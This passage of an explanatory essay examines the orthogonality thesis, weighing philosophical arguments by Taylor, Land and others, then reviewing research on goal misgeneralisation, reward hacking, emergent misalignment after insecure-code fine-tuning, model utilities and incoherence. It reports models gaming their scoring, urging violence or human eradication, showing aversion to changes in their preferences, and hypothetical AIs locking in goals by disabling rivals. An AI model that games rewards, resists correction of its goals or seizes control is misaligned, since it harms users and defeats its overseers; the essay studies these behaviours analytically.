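Every action's score shrinks by the same proportion, so the ranking doesn't change. In the example, $c$ is 2 for rain and 1 for sun, and $Z$ is 3/2.

Taylor infers that someone who sees only an agent's choices cannot say for certain which part of them comes from beliefs and which from values. Beliefs obviously depend on intelligence, so if beliefs and values are interchangeable in this way, she argues, it would be surprising if values did not depend on it too. She considers this argument weaker than her one about limited thinkers.

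The exchange works only if utility can depend on the state of the world as well as on what the agent receives. It is natural for an umbrella's value to depend on the weather, but less natural for £10 to be worth less just because it is raining. The statistician Leonard Savage's theory of choice excludes such cases by assuming that an outcome has the same value in every state, and under that assumption an agent's choices determine its probabilities. But the assumption can be false, and choices alone may not reveal that it is. Someone who would rather have a ticket that pays £10 in rain than one that pays £10 in sun probably expects rain. An ice-cream seller might choose the same ticket while expecting sun, because £10 matters more on a day without customers.

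We can't tell the two umbrella owners apart by watching them learn, either. If dark clouds are three times as likely before rain as before sun, seeing them raises the first person's probability of rain to 3/4 and the second's to 6/7, and both still take the umbrella. Asking for their forecasts does help. If it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who always gives rain a probability of 1/2 has an average log loss of 1 bit, while one who always says 2/3 has an average log loss of about 1.08 bits. Intelligence in Bostrom's sense includes skill at prediction, so evidence limits how far different beliefs can substitute for different values in an intelligent agent.

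A belief can still stand in for a desire when evidence cannot settle whether the belief is true. Taylor applies this to Yudkowsky's aliens who pay for paperclips. If the payment comes in the distant future or in another universe, believing in it has much the same effect as wanting paperclips for their own sake. She points out that more intelligent people would revise their beliefs about which aliens were honest and what they would pay for, so their apparent goal would change. However, an agent that simply wants paperclips has no belief about payment to revise.

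So the exchange shows more about the difficulty of inferring goals from behaviour than about the goals themselves. When a self-driving taxi takes a strange route, a passenger may be unable to tell whether its map or its destination is wrong, even if its program stores the two separately.

### Reasoning that never quite settles

Taylor uses logical induction to show how beliefs and values might be mixed together inside an agent. Logical induction is a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or refuted. It works like a betting market in which a growing number of programs trade on the truth of each statement. Their trades set the probabilities, and a theorem prover settles bets as it finds proofs. The method would take far too long to run in practice, but Taylor regards it as one of the best models of how a limited thinker should reason.

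The standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute some statements, for example the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets. Two logical inductors might find all the same proofs and still give this hypothesis different probabilities, such as 0.3 and 0.6. Taylor takes this as evidence against diagonality, since unlimited thought does not bring the two together. But the probabilities do change to fit each inductor's other beliefs, and it is hard to know in advance which statements will remain open. Thought therefore changes part of such a mind without leading different minds to the same answer.

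She then imagines representing an agent's utility the same way, with a symbol whose meaning the inductor has to guess. Further thought would change its judgements about what is valuable, as it changes its other judgements.

This is a possible design, but a designer could instead define utility exactly and leave the agent uncertain only about the results. Suppose an agent wants to paint a wall red if a certain digit of pi is even and blue otherwise, and nobody has computed the digit. It might favour red at first and switch to blue after finding that the digit is odd, without any change in its goal. Taylor's argument is stronger for a goal that depends on an undecidable statement, because no calculation can settle what the goal requires. The agent's actions may then depend on which programs happened to be trading in its market.

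Taylor also cites a history of proposed designs that failed. A designer gives an AI a goal and a powerful method of searching through programs, but the search finds a program that has its own goal and takes control. For example, one of the traders in a logical inductor might manipulate the probabilities for its own ends. AI safety researchers call such programs optimisation daemons. They are a serious problem for anyone who wants an AI to keep the goal it was given, but they are not evidence that capable agents cannot have arbitrary goals, since a daemon's own goal may be arbitrary.

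### Goals that refer to things that do not exist

An agent's ontology is its theory of what exists, and a goal usually depends on one. For example, an agent that wants paperclips needs some way to classify objects as paperclips, and learning more physics may change the categories it uses. Taylor argues that more intelligent agents tend to have more realistic ontologies, so if goals depend on ontologies, goals are correlated with intelligence.

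Often the change does no harm. Someone who values a wooden table and learns that wood consists of atoms can go on valuing the table, because the new theory only adds detail to the old one. Other discoveries make a goal ambiguous. Suppose an agent wants two bells to ring at the same instant on planets ten light-minutes apart. According to relativity, observers moving at different speeds disagree about which events are simultaneous. If the bells ring together for someone at rest relative to the planets, they ring about a minute apart for someone travelling from one planet towards the other at a tenth of the speed of light. Physics gives no reason to prefer either observer's clock, so the agent must decide what it now wants.

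Taylor describes this as warping the old categories to fit the new ones. An agent could try to find the translation that warps them least, but it would need a way to measure warping, and she thinks choosing a measure is more like expressing a preference than making a discovery. After studying the problem for some time, she doubts that it has a satisfactory general solution.

This is probably Taylor's best argument. It shows that an intelligent agent cannot keep every goal it started with in exactly the same form, but it applies to some goals much more than others. Paperclips are easier to preserve than simultaneous bells, because a physicist can still recognise a paperclip. Taylor thinks paperclips would also become an unnatural category for a mind far beyond the human level. An ambitious paperclip maximiser would have to decide some borderline cases, such as whether a clip made of a strange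 new form of matter counts.

The paid worker in Yudkowsky's comparison would face the same cases, however. If the aliens pay for paperclips, the worker also has to work out what they would accept as one. Both agents therefore have to do the work of translation, so it does not by itself make the one that wants paperclips for their own sake less capable. The worker can try to find out what the aliens meant, while the other agent has nobody to ask. It may have to decide arbitrarily what counts as a paperclip, and then carry on making them.

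Taylor's rough guess is that intelligence and goals are 3 degrees apart, which would make them almost diagonal, though she admits she does not know what such an angle would measure. None of her arguments seems to support a figure so close to full convergence, because they give reasons for goals to change with intelligence but do little to show where the changes lead.

### Land's convergence on intelligence

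Pollack's *Of Machines and Monkeys* quotes the British philosopher Nick Land's claim that "Omohundro drives exhaust the domain of real purposes". Omohundro drives are convergent instrumental goals, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources. Land argues that every final value in nature began as an instrumental one. Loyalty, for instance, may have evolved because it helped people's ancestors to survive and reproduce, but people now value it for its own sake. Land thinks these drives lead towards intelligence itself, because the greatest of them is the drive to become more intelligent, which helps with everything else. He does not expect the result to be kind to humans.

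Pollack finds this history of values plausible but rejects the conclusion. If nature has no higher purpose, people are free to choose whatever goals they like, including loving their neighbours. The history may even support divergence rather than convergence, because if any useful means can turn into a final value, there could be as many final values as useful means. Evolution has produced creatures that enjoy sweet food, friendship, status and music, and few people make increasing their own intelligence the purpose of their lives.

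*Artificial Will* uses Friedrich Nietzsche's idea of the will to power to reach a conclusion like Land's. An agent needs resources, creativity and better thinking to get whatever it wants, and *Artificial Will* infers from this that acquiring such means is the true end of all intelligence. This does not follow, because an agent can need something for every goal without having it as its final goal, just as a taxi needs fuel for every journey even though its passengers are travelling for other reasons.

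Land also retells the story of Gandhi and the pill, with a pill that would make Gandhi far more intelligent but might change his values in ways he cannot predict. Land thinks that refusing this pill means trusting something else more than intelligence to guide one's actions, and that nobody can do this consistently.

A paperclip maximiser could treat the choice as a gamble. Suppose it expects to make a million paperclips without the pill, a billion if it takes the pill and its goal survives, and none if its goal changes. It should take the pill if the chance that its goal survives is greater than 1 in 1,000. So Land has found a way an agent might lose its goal by pursuing it. But the agent would be taking the risk to make more paperclips, and if it could wait, it would do better to look for a safer pill.

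### Competition between agents

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* turns Land's view into a claim about competition. It argues that among agents that have to survive, improve themselves and compete in rich environments, those whose goals directly favour intelligence and keeping options open will have an advantage over those with narrow goals. It does not argue that a superintelligence would abandon its goal on moral grounds.

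The essay lists the burdens of a narrow goal. A paperclip maximiser has to keep its concept of a paperclip intact as its understanding of the world changes. It has to keep treating paperclips as its final goal after learning that the goal was an accident of training, and refuse changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptable. It also has to defend itself against rivals that have none of these burdens.

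Even a small burden could matter over a long period. Suppose that intelligence-seekers and paperclip maximisers begin with equal resources. The intelligence-seekers' resources grow by 10% a year, while the paperclip maximisers' resources grow by 9%, because the maximisers use some of their effort to look after their goal. After 500 years the intelligence-seekers have about 96 times as much.

This calculation assumes that the paperclip maximisers grow more slowly, which is the point in dispute. A patient paperclip maximiser has good reason to acquire resources and improve its thinking before making paperclips. Until then it could behave exactly like an agent that wants intelligence for its own sake, and competition would not select against it. The essay accepts that an agent can pursue intelligence as a means, but replies that its motives must also survive reflection and unforeseen changes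 in its picture of the world. That may be true, but the essay doesn't estimate how much of a disadvantage this would be. The disadvantage could be tiny for an agent that can store an exact copy of its goal and check it occasionally.

Selection also may not favour intelligence at all. A commenter on the essay argued that ants are very successful because they suit their surroundings, and that large numbers of simple, fast-copying programs might defeat a few very intelligent ones. The author replied that ants are not competing with humans to control the future, and that humans could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt. This is a fair reply about ants, but it shows that the argument depends on which competition matters.

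The essay's evidence from people is also mixed. In its examples, simple evolved drives grew into something much larger. An urge to explore the next valley became an effort to map the early universe, and a desire for status led some people to devote their lives to chess. This makes it doubtful that an AI's goal would stay as narrow as its training target. But people's drives have grown in many directions, which fits Taylor's obliqueness thesis better than Land's convergence.

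To its credit, the essay names five findings that would count against it. Each has a complication.

| Finding that would count against the essay | Complication |
|---|---|
| Increasingly capable models keep their literal training targets through major changes in ontology | A model that lost its target might acquire any new goal, not only intelligence |
| AIs that modify themselves protect arbitrary goals and do not drift towards gaining more options | Having more options helps with almost any goal, so drift is hard to tell from good planning |
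| Agents that optimise for intelligence routinely lose to agents with rigid, narrow targets in complex environments | The winner may depend on the environment |
| Reflection does not tend to unsettle narrow goals in people or AIs | AIs that learn from human writing may only be copying how people talk about changing their minds |
| A single dominant AI locks in a narrow goal before competition can act | By then it would be too late for the finding to be useful |

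An experiment that ends at a time the agent knows in advance might be more informative than any of these. An agent that wants resources only as a means should spend them on its goal before time runs out, while one that has come to want them for their own sake should keep collecting them until the end.

### An early winner

Competition can change goals only while it lasts. The essay calls lock-in the strongest objection to its view. Lock-in would happen if an AI with a narrow goal became powerful so quickly that it could disable all its rivals and prevent new ones from arising. In the earlier example, if the paperclip maximisers began with 1,000 times as much as the intelligence-seekers, the intelligence-seekers would need more than 750 years to catch up, and the paperclip maximisers could use that time to stop them.

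The essay replies that even after the winner ruled everything, it would still need intelligence to repair itself, control its descendants and prepare for threats it could not fully predict. But this is again only a reason to use intelligence, and the winner could still value paperclips more. The need to control descendants is a better objection, since a ruler spread across many star systems might be unable to keep distant copies of itself from changing. That would depend on how reliably it could copy its goal and check the copies.

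The essay also finds it contradictory that an AI could be reflective enough to defeat every rival and yet never notice that its goal was an accident of training. There is no contradiction, because the AI could notice this and keep the goal anyway. Most people who know that their love for their children came from evolution do not love their children any less.

Lock-in matters for the risk as well as the theory. The essay accepts that a brittle system with a narrow goal could do great damage if it had money, laboratories and the ability to break into computers. Even if competition favoured broader goals in the long run, that would not help the people harmed before then.

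None of these arguments refutes weak orthogonality. The essay concedes it, and one of Taylor's reasons for rejecting diagonality is that a paperclip maximiser seems coherent. A designer who understood minds well enough could presumably build one without using competition to select it. Selection arguments are much more relevant to the statistical reading of the thesis, that intelligence and goals are uncorrelated among real AIs. If the same process shapes both, some correlation is likely.

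### Selection for usefulness

The direction of that correlation depends on what does the selecting. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, an August 2026 paper, also begins with natural selection but comes to almost the opposite conclusion about machines. Living things die unless they continually take in energy and rebuild themselves. Evolution has therefore given them internal substitutes for natural selection, which the paper calls vicarious selectors. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous before the poison can kill it. Language models do not have to keep themselves alive. Developers and users select them for usefulness, so the paper predicts that they will be eager to please and have no drive of their own to survive or dominate.

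Land's argument and this one can both be right about different circumstances. Wolves live by hunting and sheepdogs by pleasing farmers, so they face very different pressures. If AIs ever copy and modify themselves without people choosing which copies to keep, their situation will be more like the wolf's. Even selection for usefulness might leave some survival-like tendencies, since someone who gives an AI a week's work will prefer one that keeps going after an interruption. Measurements on trained models are a better guide to what this preference produces than an analogy with animals.

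The paper's other main argument is that no computer could examine every possibility, so an intelligent agent must ignore nearly everything and attend to what is relevant. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, a chess game could go in about $4 \times 10^{88}$ ways. A 500-word answer with 10,000 choices for each word could take $10^{2000}$ forms. Working out what is relevant is a version of the frame problem in AI research, and living things solve it by letting their values direct their attention. The paper concludes that an AI with values separate from its knowledge and a single goal to maximise, such as making paperclips, would be overwhelmed. It could never list every obstacle, from rust and termites to software bugs, let alone plan for them all.

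The numbers are a good reason to doubt that any real agent will maximise anything perfectly. But an agent can pursue one goal without listing every obstacle to it, as a company can make a profit without a plan for every possible disaster. It needs some way to decide what is relevant, but this does not have to come from human values. A paperclip maximiser could estimate what leads to more paperclips, much as a chess program estimates who is winning. Such estimates may be harder to learn for some goals than others, but the paper does not show that they are available only for goals people would approve of.

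According to the paper, language models avoid the frame problem by learning human knowledge and human values together from the same texts. A model asked to design a very productive paperclip factory would not suggest using human flesh as raw material, because almost nothing in its training makes that a plausible continuation. This reasonably describes how a model might behave in an ordinary conversation, but the same texts also contain murderers' confessions, war plans and stories about ruthless machines. The model therefore learns something about what a ruthless engineer would propose as well as what a decent one would, and the prompt affects which kind of proposal it produces.

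## What trained AI systems show about capability and goals

Experiments on trained models can show how far goals vary independently of capability under the training methods that developers use. The results are relevant to the statistical reading of the orthogonality thesis and, to a lesser extent, to Armstrong's claims about agents that people could build. They cannot show whether a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is logically possible.

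Most of the results allow more than one interpretation. A model's goals may depend on its training data, in which case developers could get different goals at the same level of capability by changing the data, as one would expect if the thesis is true. More capable models may instead come to share certain goals whatever their data, which would refute the statistical reading. Or the models may have no stable goals, in which case the thesis barely applies to them, because it concerns agents that have such goals.

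### Rewards and goals

Reinforcement learning seems to offer the most direct evidence that goals and capability are independent, since developers can train a system to excel at earning almost any reward. Dung treats a goal as a pattern in a system's behaviour, and on this view the reward appears to determine the system's final goal. He also applies the argument to commercial language models, because their post-training usually rewards answers that people rate highly.

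One limit on training is that the reward can't be too rare. Suppose a robot must choose correctly among four moves twenty times in a row to get any reward. If it starts by moving at random, it will succeed about once in a trillion attempts, so it has practically nothing to learn from. Developers can add small rewards for progress, but only if they know what counts as progress. Some goals are therefore much harder to train than others.

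A more serious problem is that the reward may not determine which goal the agent learns. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent rewarded for reaching a coin in a platform game. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. In tests with the coin elsewhere, the agent still jumped skilfully over the obstacles but often ran past the coin to the end. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extends the idea to other kinds of learning. In this sense, a model misgeneralises if it has the abilities that the intended goal requires but behaves in new situations as though it had a different goal.

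The game supports one half of Dung's argument, because the agent's skill carried over to the new levels without the intended goal. An agent can therefore have the skill without the goal. The game weakens the other half, because "get the coin" and "go to the end" had earned exactly the same reward, so something other than the reward must have determined which goal the agent learned.

In language models too, developers can train on almost any reward, but the choice of reward does not by itself determine the model's goal. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) studied models that learned to reward hack, or exploit flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task properly. These models also became more misaligned in general, behaving in other ways their developers would not want. But when the training prompts presented hacking as acceptable, models that learned to hack ended up about as well behaved as models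 that never did. The rewards favoured hacking in both cases, so the difference came from the prompts.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that a little extra training on one subject can change how a model behaves on many others. They fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code. Afterwards the model sometimes told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly, or called for the eradication of humanity. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect.

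The bad answers were a minority. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of 20% on eight questions that Betley's team had picked as interesting, but only 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

If the model's capability stayed the same while its dispositions changed, this nearly demonstrates that the two can vary separately. Betley's team found little loss of capability on some standard tests. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, consider such tests too narrow, because fine-tuning can damage general reasoning, and a confused model might give harmful advice by mistake.

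In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found a stronger one after fine-tuning on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They also trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning with an automatic grader that rewarded wrong answers, and in many cases it too became broadly misaligned. Because a grader's score carries much less information than thousands of written examples, they inferred that the training was probably drawing on something the model had already learned.

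To look for it, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. Out of 2.1 million features, the one that controlled misalignment most strongly, which they called the "toxic persona", was normally active on speech by morally questionable characters. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down made the fine-tuned models behave better. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) did similar work on four open models. They also searched a million web documents for the likely origins of such features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

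These findings favour the view that a model's goals depend on its training data. The models learned the villain character from human writing, and fine-tuning on examples of bad code or advice made them more likely to answer in the villain's style. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning helps to predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions will be afterwards.

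It is less clear that the fine-tuned models have acquired a goal. Wang and colleagues removed nearly all the misalignment from one model with fewer than 150 examples of secure code, which suggests that the original change was shallow. But even a model with a firm goal could do little to resist fine-tuning.

Retraining a misaligned model on safe examples may also be less reliable than it looks. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) misaligned a model with risky financial advice and then trained it on safe advice. Forty safe examples seemed to be enough to realign the model, which then stayed aligned through a second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could misalign the model again.

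Misalignment is also hard to measure. Gupta and colleagues scored the same answers with different AI judges and slightly different cut-offs, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a small model on unpopular but harmless aesthetic preferences, after which 5.88% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. A rate of a few per cent may therefore result from training on unusual data, even if that data is harmless.

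The most careful test of whether capability stays intact is Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of thirteen datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and hostility to humans. They left out questions on the subject of the fine-tuning, and they tested knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following separately. If a model shows some behaviour at rate $r$ before fine-tuning and $r'$ afterwards, its shift is

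$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

A rise from 20% to 60% is a shift of 0.5, or half of the largest rise possible. The averages over all datasets were:

| Model (billions of parameters) | Average shift | Change in capability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3 (14) | 0.565 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3 (70) | 0.306 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3 (8) | 0.236 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3 (12) | 0.220 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3 (4) | 0.217 | −5.9 |
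| Qwen3 (32) | 0.197 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4 (31) | 0.079 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8 (27) | 0.001 | +0.2 |

Models fine-tuned on good answers to the same prompts hardly changed. Ministral's high score may partly reflect lost ability, but the smaller Gemma-3 lost nearly as much and shifted far less. Llama-3.3 and the larger Gemma-3 both became clearly worse behaved with little or no loss on the tests. The tests miss some damage, though, since the smaller Qwen3 gained a point on them even as its share of coherent answers fell by more than 26 points.

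On balance, dispositions can change a good deal while measured capability stays about the same, but the changes do not look like the adoption of one particular bad goal. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models that had identical misalignment rates on Betley's eight questions. In 68% of the pairs, the two models' shifts differed by more than 0.2 on at least one kind of behaviour, most often deception.

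Capability might still affect how far a model's behaviour changes. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o and twelve open models of up to 671 billion parameters on insecure code, and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. The correlation between model size and the severity of the change was 0.67, and it rose to 0.90 when they trained on reckless medical advice instead. Only two of the open models showed the effect of insecure code consistently, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size, but their largest model had only 70 billion parameters, so both studies could be right.

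The two newest models in the table changed least, possibly because newer models are more resistant to fine-tuning. For Qwen3.8, the reason may instead be its design, since the fine-tuning method altered the attention components in only 16 of its 64 layers.

Insecure code made the largest models behave much worse than secure code did, so even if larger models are more susceptible, capability is not what moves them towards a particular goal. More capable models may generalise further from whatever they learn. Schreiber and Goldstein also found that skill and disposition changed at different times. In the runs where insecure code caused misalignment, the models had learned 93% of the coding task on average before the misalignment appeared, so stopping early gave almost the full skill without the bad behaviour. Stopping early worked much less well for reckless medical advice, because the skill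 itself is a way of harming people.

### Preferences that become more alike

Betley's experiment changed a model's dispositions, whereas *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the preferences models already have depend on capability. The researchers gave 23 language models pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%, and asked which outcome the model would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders because models sometimes favour whichever option comes first.

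They then fitted a utility function to each model's choices. Each outcome $x$ has an average utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$, which allows for some inconsistency. The probability that the model prefers $x$ to $y$ is

$$\Pr(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{s}\right), \qquad s^2 = \sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2$$

The function $\Phi$ uses the normal curve to turn the utility gap, measured in units of $s$, into a probability. If the average utilities are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the outcome with the higher average utility 84% of the time.

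The function fitted larger models better. Larger models also had fewer of the three-way preference cycles that the money pump argument relies on. Random choices would produce cycles in 25% of triples, but the largest models had them in less than 1%. This agrees with Taylor's argument that intelligent agents tend to get rid of inconsistent preferences. Like her argument, it does not establish what the preferences are about.

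Mazeika and colleagues also found that the better two models scored on a broad exam of general knowledge, the more similar their utilities tended to be. This is a greater challenge to the statistical reading. If intelligence caused the similarity, an observer could infer something about a model's values from its test scores alone.

The researchers instead suspect that large models agree because they learn from much of the same text. A more capable model learns its text more thoroughly, so models trained on similar text will agree more as they improve, whatever values that text contains. Their agreement would therefore not show that all capable models arrive at the same values. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to train equally capable models on texts with very different values.

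In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly on test questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. This suggests that training data influences a model's preferences and that, at least in this small model, capability alone did not determine them.

Developers are unlikely to have chosen some of these preferences. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models were also more averse to futures in which their preferences were reversed, as one would expect if capable agents protect their goals. But these were answers to hypothetical questions, and the researchers do not take them as evidence that current models actively resist changes to their values.

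*Incoherent Values?* (2026) objects that a utility function can fit a fixed list of choices without reflecting values that extend to new cases. Someone who cares about whales, for instance, should prefer saving a hundred to saving ten, and ten to saving one. The study used 100 "ladders" of this kind, each with seven versions of a statement that differ in a single relevant property. GPT-5.4 scored 58.6% for coherence, while the smaller GPT-5.4-Mini scored 74.3%. At least in this model family, scale did not make values more coherent in this stricter sense.

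It is also unclear whether these preferences influence behaviour. In Mazeika's study, the largest models named their top-rated option a little over 60% of the time when they could answer freely. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the original procedure on seven newer models and again found that a utility function predicted their choices well, with an average accuracy of 94.4%. Size no longer seemed to matter much, as a model with nine billion parameters did about as well as the far larger DeepSeek-V3.2. But the study also found that the preferences failed to work as incentives, so these models may have consistent preferences about outcomes without having those outcomes as goals.

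### Random errors and wrong goals

An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal should tend to go wrong in the same way each time, while the errors of a system with no stable goal should be more scattered. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from a research programme at the AI company Anthropic, tried to measure the difference. They usually gave a model each task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

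$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one, and variance is the scatter of its results around that average. Incoherence here means the share of total error that comes from variance.

Suppose two programs each pass five out of ten tests on average. One always passes the same five, so all its error is bias and its incoherence is 0. The other passes each test on a random half of its attempts. Its average result on each test is 0.5, which gives a squared bias of 0.25, a variance of 0.25 and an incoherence of 0.5.

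The tasks included science questions, repairs to real software and questions about AI safety. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. In every setting, models were more incoherent when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Sonnet 4 responded differently almost every time the researchers repeated a question about disconnection.

Model size had a less regular effect. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but no more coherent, and sometimes less, on the hardest ones. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that the networks improved faster at identifying the right target than at reaching it reliably.

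Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AIs fail at complex tasks, their failures will probably be inconsistent and serve no stable goal. This need not conflict with the finding that larger models have more consistent preferences, since a model could rank 500 outcomes consistently and still give different answers each time it tries a hard physics problem.

The same example shows a weakness in the conclusion. Most of the tasks measured whether a model was correct, not what it was trying to do. A chess player may make a different blunder in every difficult game and still want to win all of them. The online essay *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* argues that the paper shifts between its technical definition of incoherence and the ordinary meaning of the word. Another critique, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, adds that the measure combines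 errors that have different causes and would need different remedies.

*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the main experiment does not settle what causes the incoherence, because it sorts questions by how long the models reasoned. Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could be the cause. Hägele and colleagues partly address this by also comparing long and short attempts at the *same* question. The longer attempts were more incoherent but about equally accurate. Instructing a model to reason for longer had a much weaker effect, and usually reduced incoherence slightly. Long reasoning may therefore be a sign that an attempt has become confused rather than the cause.

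The study also provides little evidence about the case that most worries people who cite the orthogonality thesis. Its tasks had clear and correct targets, so a model had hardly any chance to learn the wrong objective. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge this. They fear that if developers trained a very capable model on a badly chosen objective, its remaining errors would be mostly consistent, because the random errors would shrink as the model improved while the mistake in the objective would remain.

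## The prediction version and how it is derived

According to the prediction orthogonality thesis, one model can produce many agents with different goals, whereas most of these experiments treat a trained model as having a single set of goals. Janus writes that a model trained to predict "can simulate agents who optimize toward any objectives, with any degree of optimality", and adds in parentheses that the degree is "bounded above but not below by the model's power". Optimality here means how well an agent's actions serve its goal, so a model that can simulate a chess master should also be able to simulate a beginner, or a master who is trying to lose. In a footnote, janus assumes that training has succeeded in making the model predict rather than pursue some other aim.

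It would be much less interesting to claim that for every agent, someone could train a separate model to imitate it. The thesis concerns a single model $m$ that can simulate any agent $a$ within its power, given a suitable opening text $x$:

$$\exists m\ \forall a\ \exists x:\ m \text{ continues } x \text{ as } a \text{ would}$$

### The predictor and its characters

janus calls the model a simulator and its characters simulacra, and compares them to the laws of physics and the things that obey those laws. The same laws govern a burglar and the police officer chasing him, but nobody concludes that physics is on either one's side. The blog Astral Codex Ten uses the same comparison to explain why a language model trained only on text is not an agent in any useful sense. One could say that its goal is to complete text, but one could equally say that the goal of physics is to make things happen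 according to physical law.

A character's mistakes are therefore a poor measure of the model's ability. Astral Codex Ten retells a story about a user who asked a model a question and got a poor answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer it and got a good one. The model already had the knowledge, but a good answer was not the most likely continuation of the first prompt.

The model's predictions need not help the character, either. After the general gives her orders for taking the bridge, the most likely continuation may be that the bridge collapses, because overconfident characters often fail in stories. Characters in the same story can also want incompatible things. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from the base model behind Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, but he has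 been quietly pursuing the same job and gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story well, the model has to represent what both of them want.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) claims that language models can simulate goal-directed behaviour in some contexts, which is more modest than janus's claim. It holds that in those contexts they have beliefs and goals in the same sense as software that plans a robot's movements. According to *On the functional self of LLMs*, a base model has no reason to identify with any of the people or processes it has learned to predict.

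### The steps of the derivation

janus derives the thesis in one sentence, from the classical orthogonality thesis and the assumption that agents can in principle be predicted. A conclusion about trained models needs at least two more steps:

1. Agents with any combination of goal and competence are possible.
2. It is possible in principle to predict what each of them would do.
3. A model trained on prediction can make these predictions accurately, for agents within its power.
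4. Sampling from accurate predictions reproduces an agent's behaviour.
5. So a model trained on prediction can simulate agents with any combination of goal and competence, within its power.

The classical thesis supplies only the first premise. The weak form is enough for this, because a predictor can simulate defective agents as well as sound ones. The weak form covers only highly intelligent agents, whereas Bostrom also includes less capable ones, but this gap is easy to fill by making an agent less capable.

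If the strong form were false, some simulated agents would be less competent, but users might not lose much. Suppose again that an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake must have a blind spot, and so makes only a million while a paid worker makes a trillion. A faithful simulation of the first agent would also make only a million, but someone who wanted a trillion could have the same model simulate the paid worker.

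The exceptions to the classical thesis also apply to the prediction version. For example, if no agent could function with a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to describe, there is no such agent to simulate.

### Why log loss favours no goal

The third premise depends on what training rewards. Suppose that after a certain opening text, the true probability of each possible next token $y$ is $p(y)$, and the model gives it probability $q(y)$. The model's expected log loss is

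$$-\sum_y p(y)\log q(y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y) + \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The first term on the right is the uncertainty in the text itself, which the model cannot change. Because $\ln t$ is never greater than $t - 1$, the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when $q$ equals $p$. The expected loss is therefore lowest when the model gives every token its true probability.

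In the formula for expected utility, the agent's utility function determines which action it chooses. The formula for log loss contains no utility function, so an author's goals affect the loss only by making some tokens more likely than others.

Suppose two authors write about what colour a town should paint its buses, using only the words "red" and "blue". One campaigns for red and writes "red" 90% of the time. The other campaigns for blue and writes "red" only 10% of the time. At the start, either is equally likely to be the author. If the text begins with two reds, the probability that the red campaigner is writing it is

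$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9^2}{0.5 \times 0.9^2 + 0.5 \times 0.1^2} = \frac{0.81}{0.82} \approx 0.988$$

and the probability that the next word is also "red" is $0.988 \times 0.9 + 0.012 \times 0.1 \approx 0.89$. The best possible predictor gives these probabilities:

| Text so far | Red campaigner is the author | Next word is "red" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| red | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| red red | 0.988 | 0.89 |
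| red blue | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| blue blue | 0.012 | 0.11 |

The same predictor can thus produce text that serves opposite goals, depending on how the text begins. Favouring either side would increase its loss. After two reds, the correct probability of 0.89 for "red" gives an expected loss of about 0.50 bits. A bias towards blue that lowered this probability to 0.5 would raise the expected loss to 1 bit, and a bias towards red that raised it to 0.99 would give an expected loss of about 0.74 bits. The predictor also could not reduce its loss by steering the authors towards words that are easier to predict, because the training text is already written.

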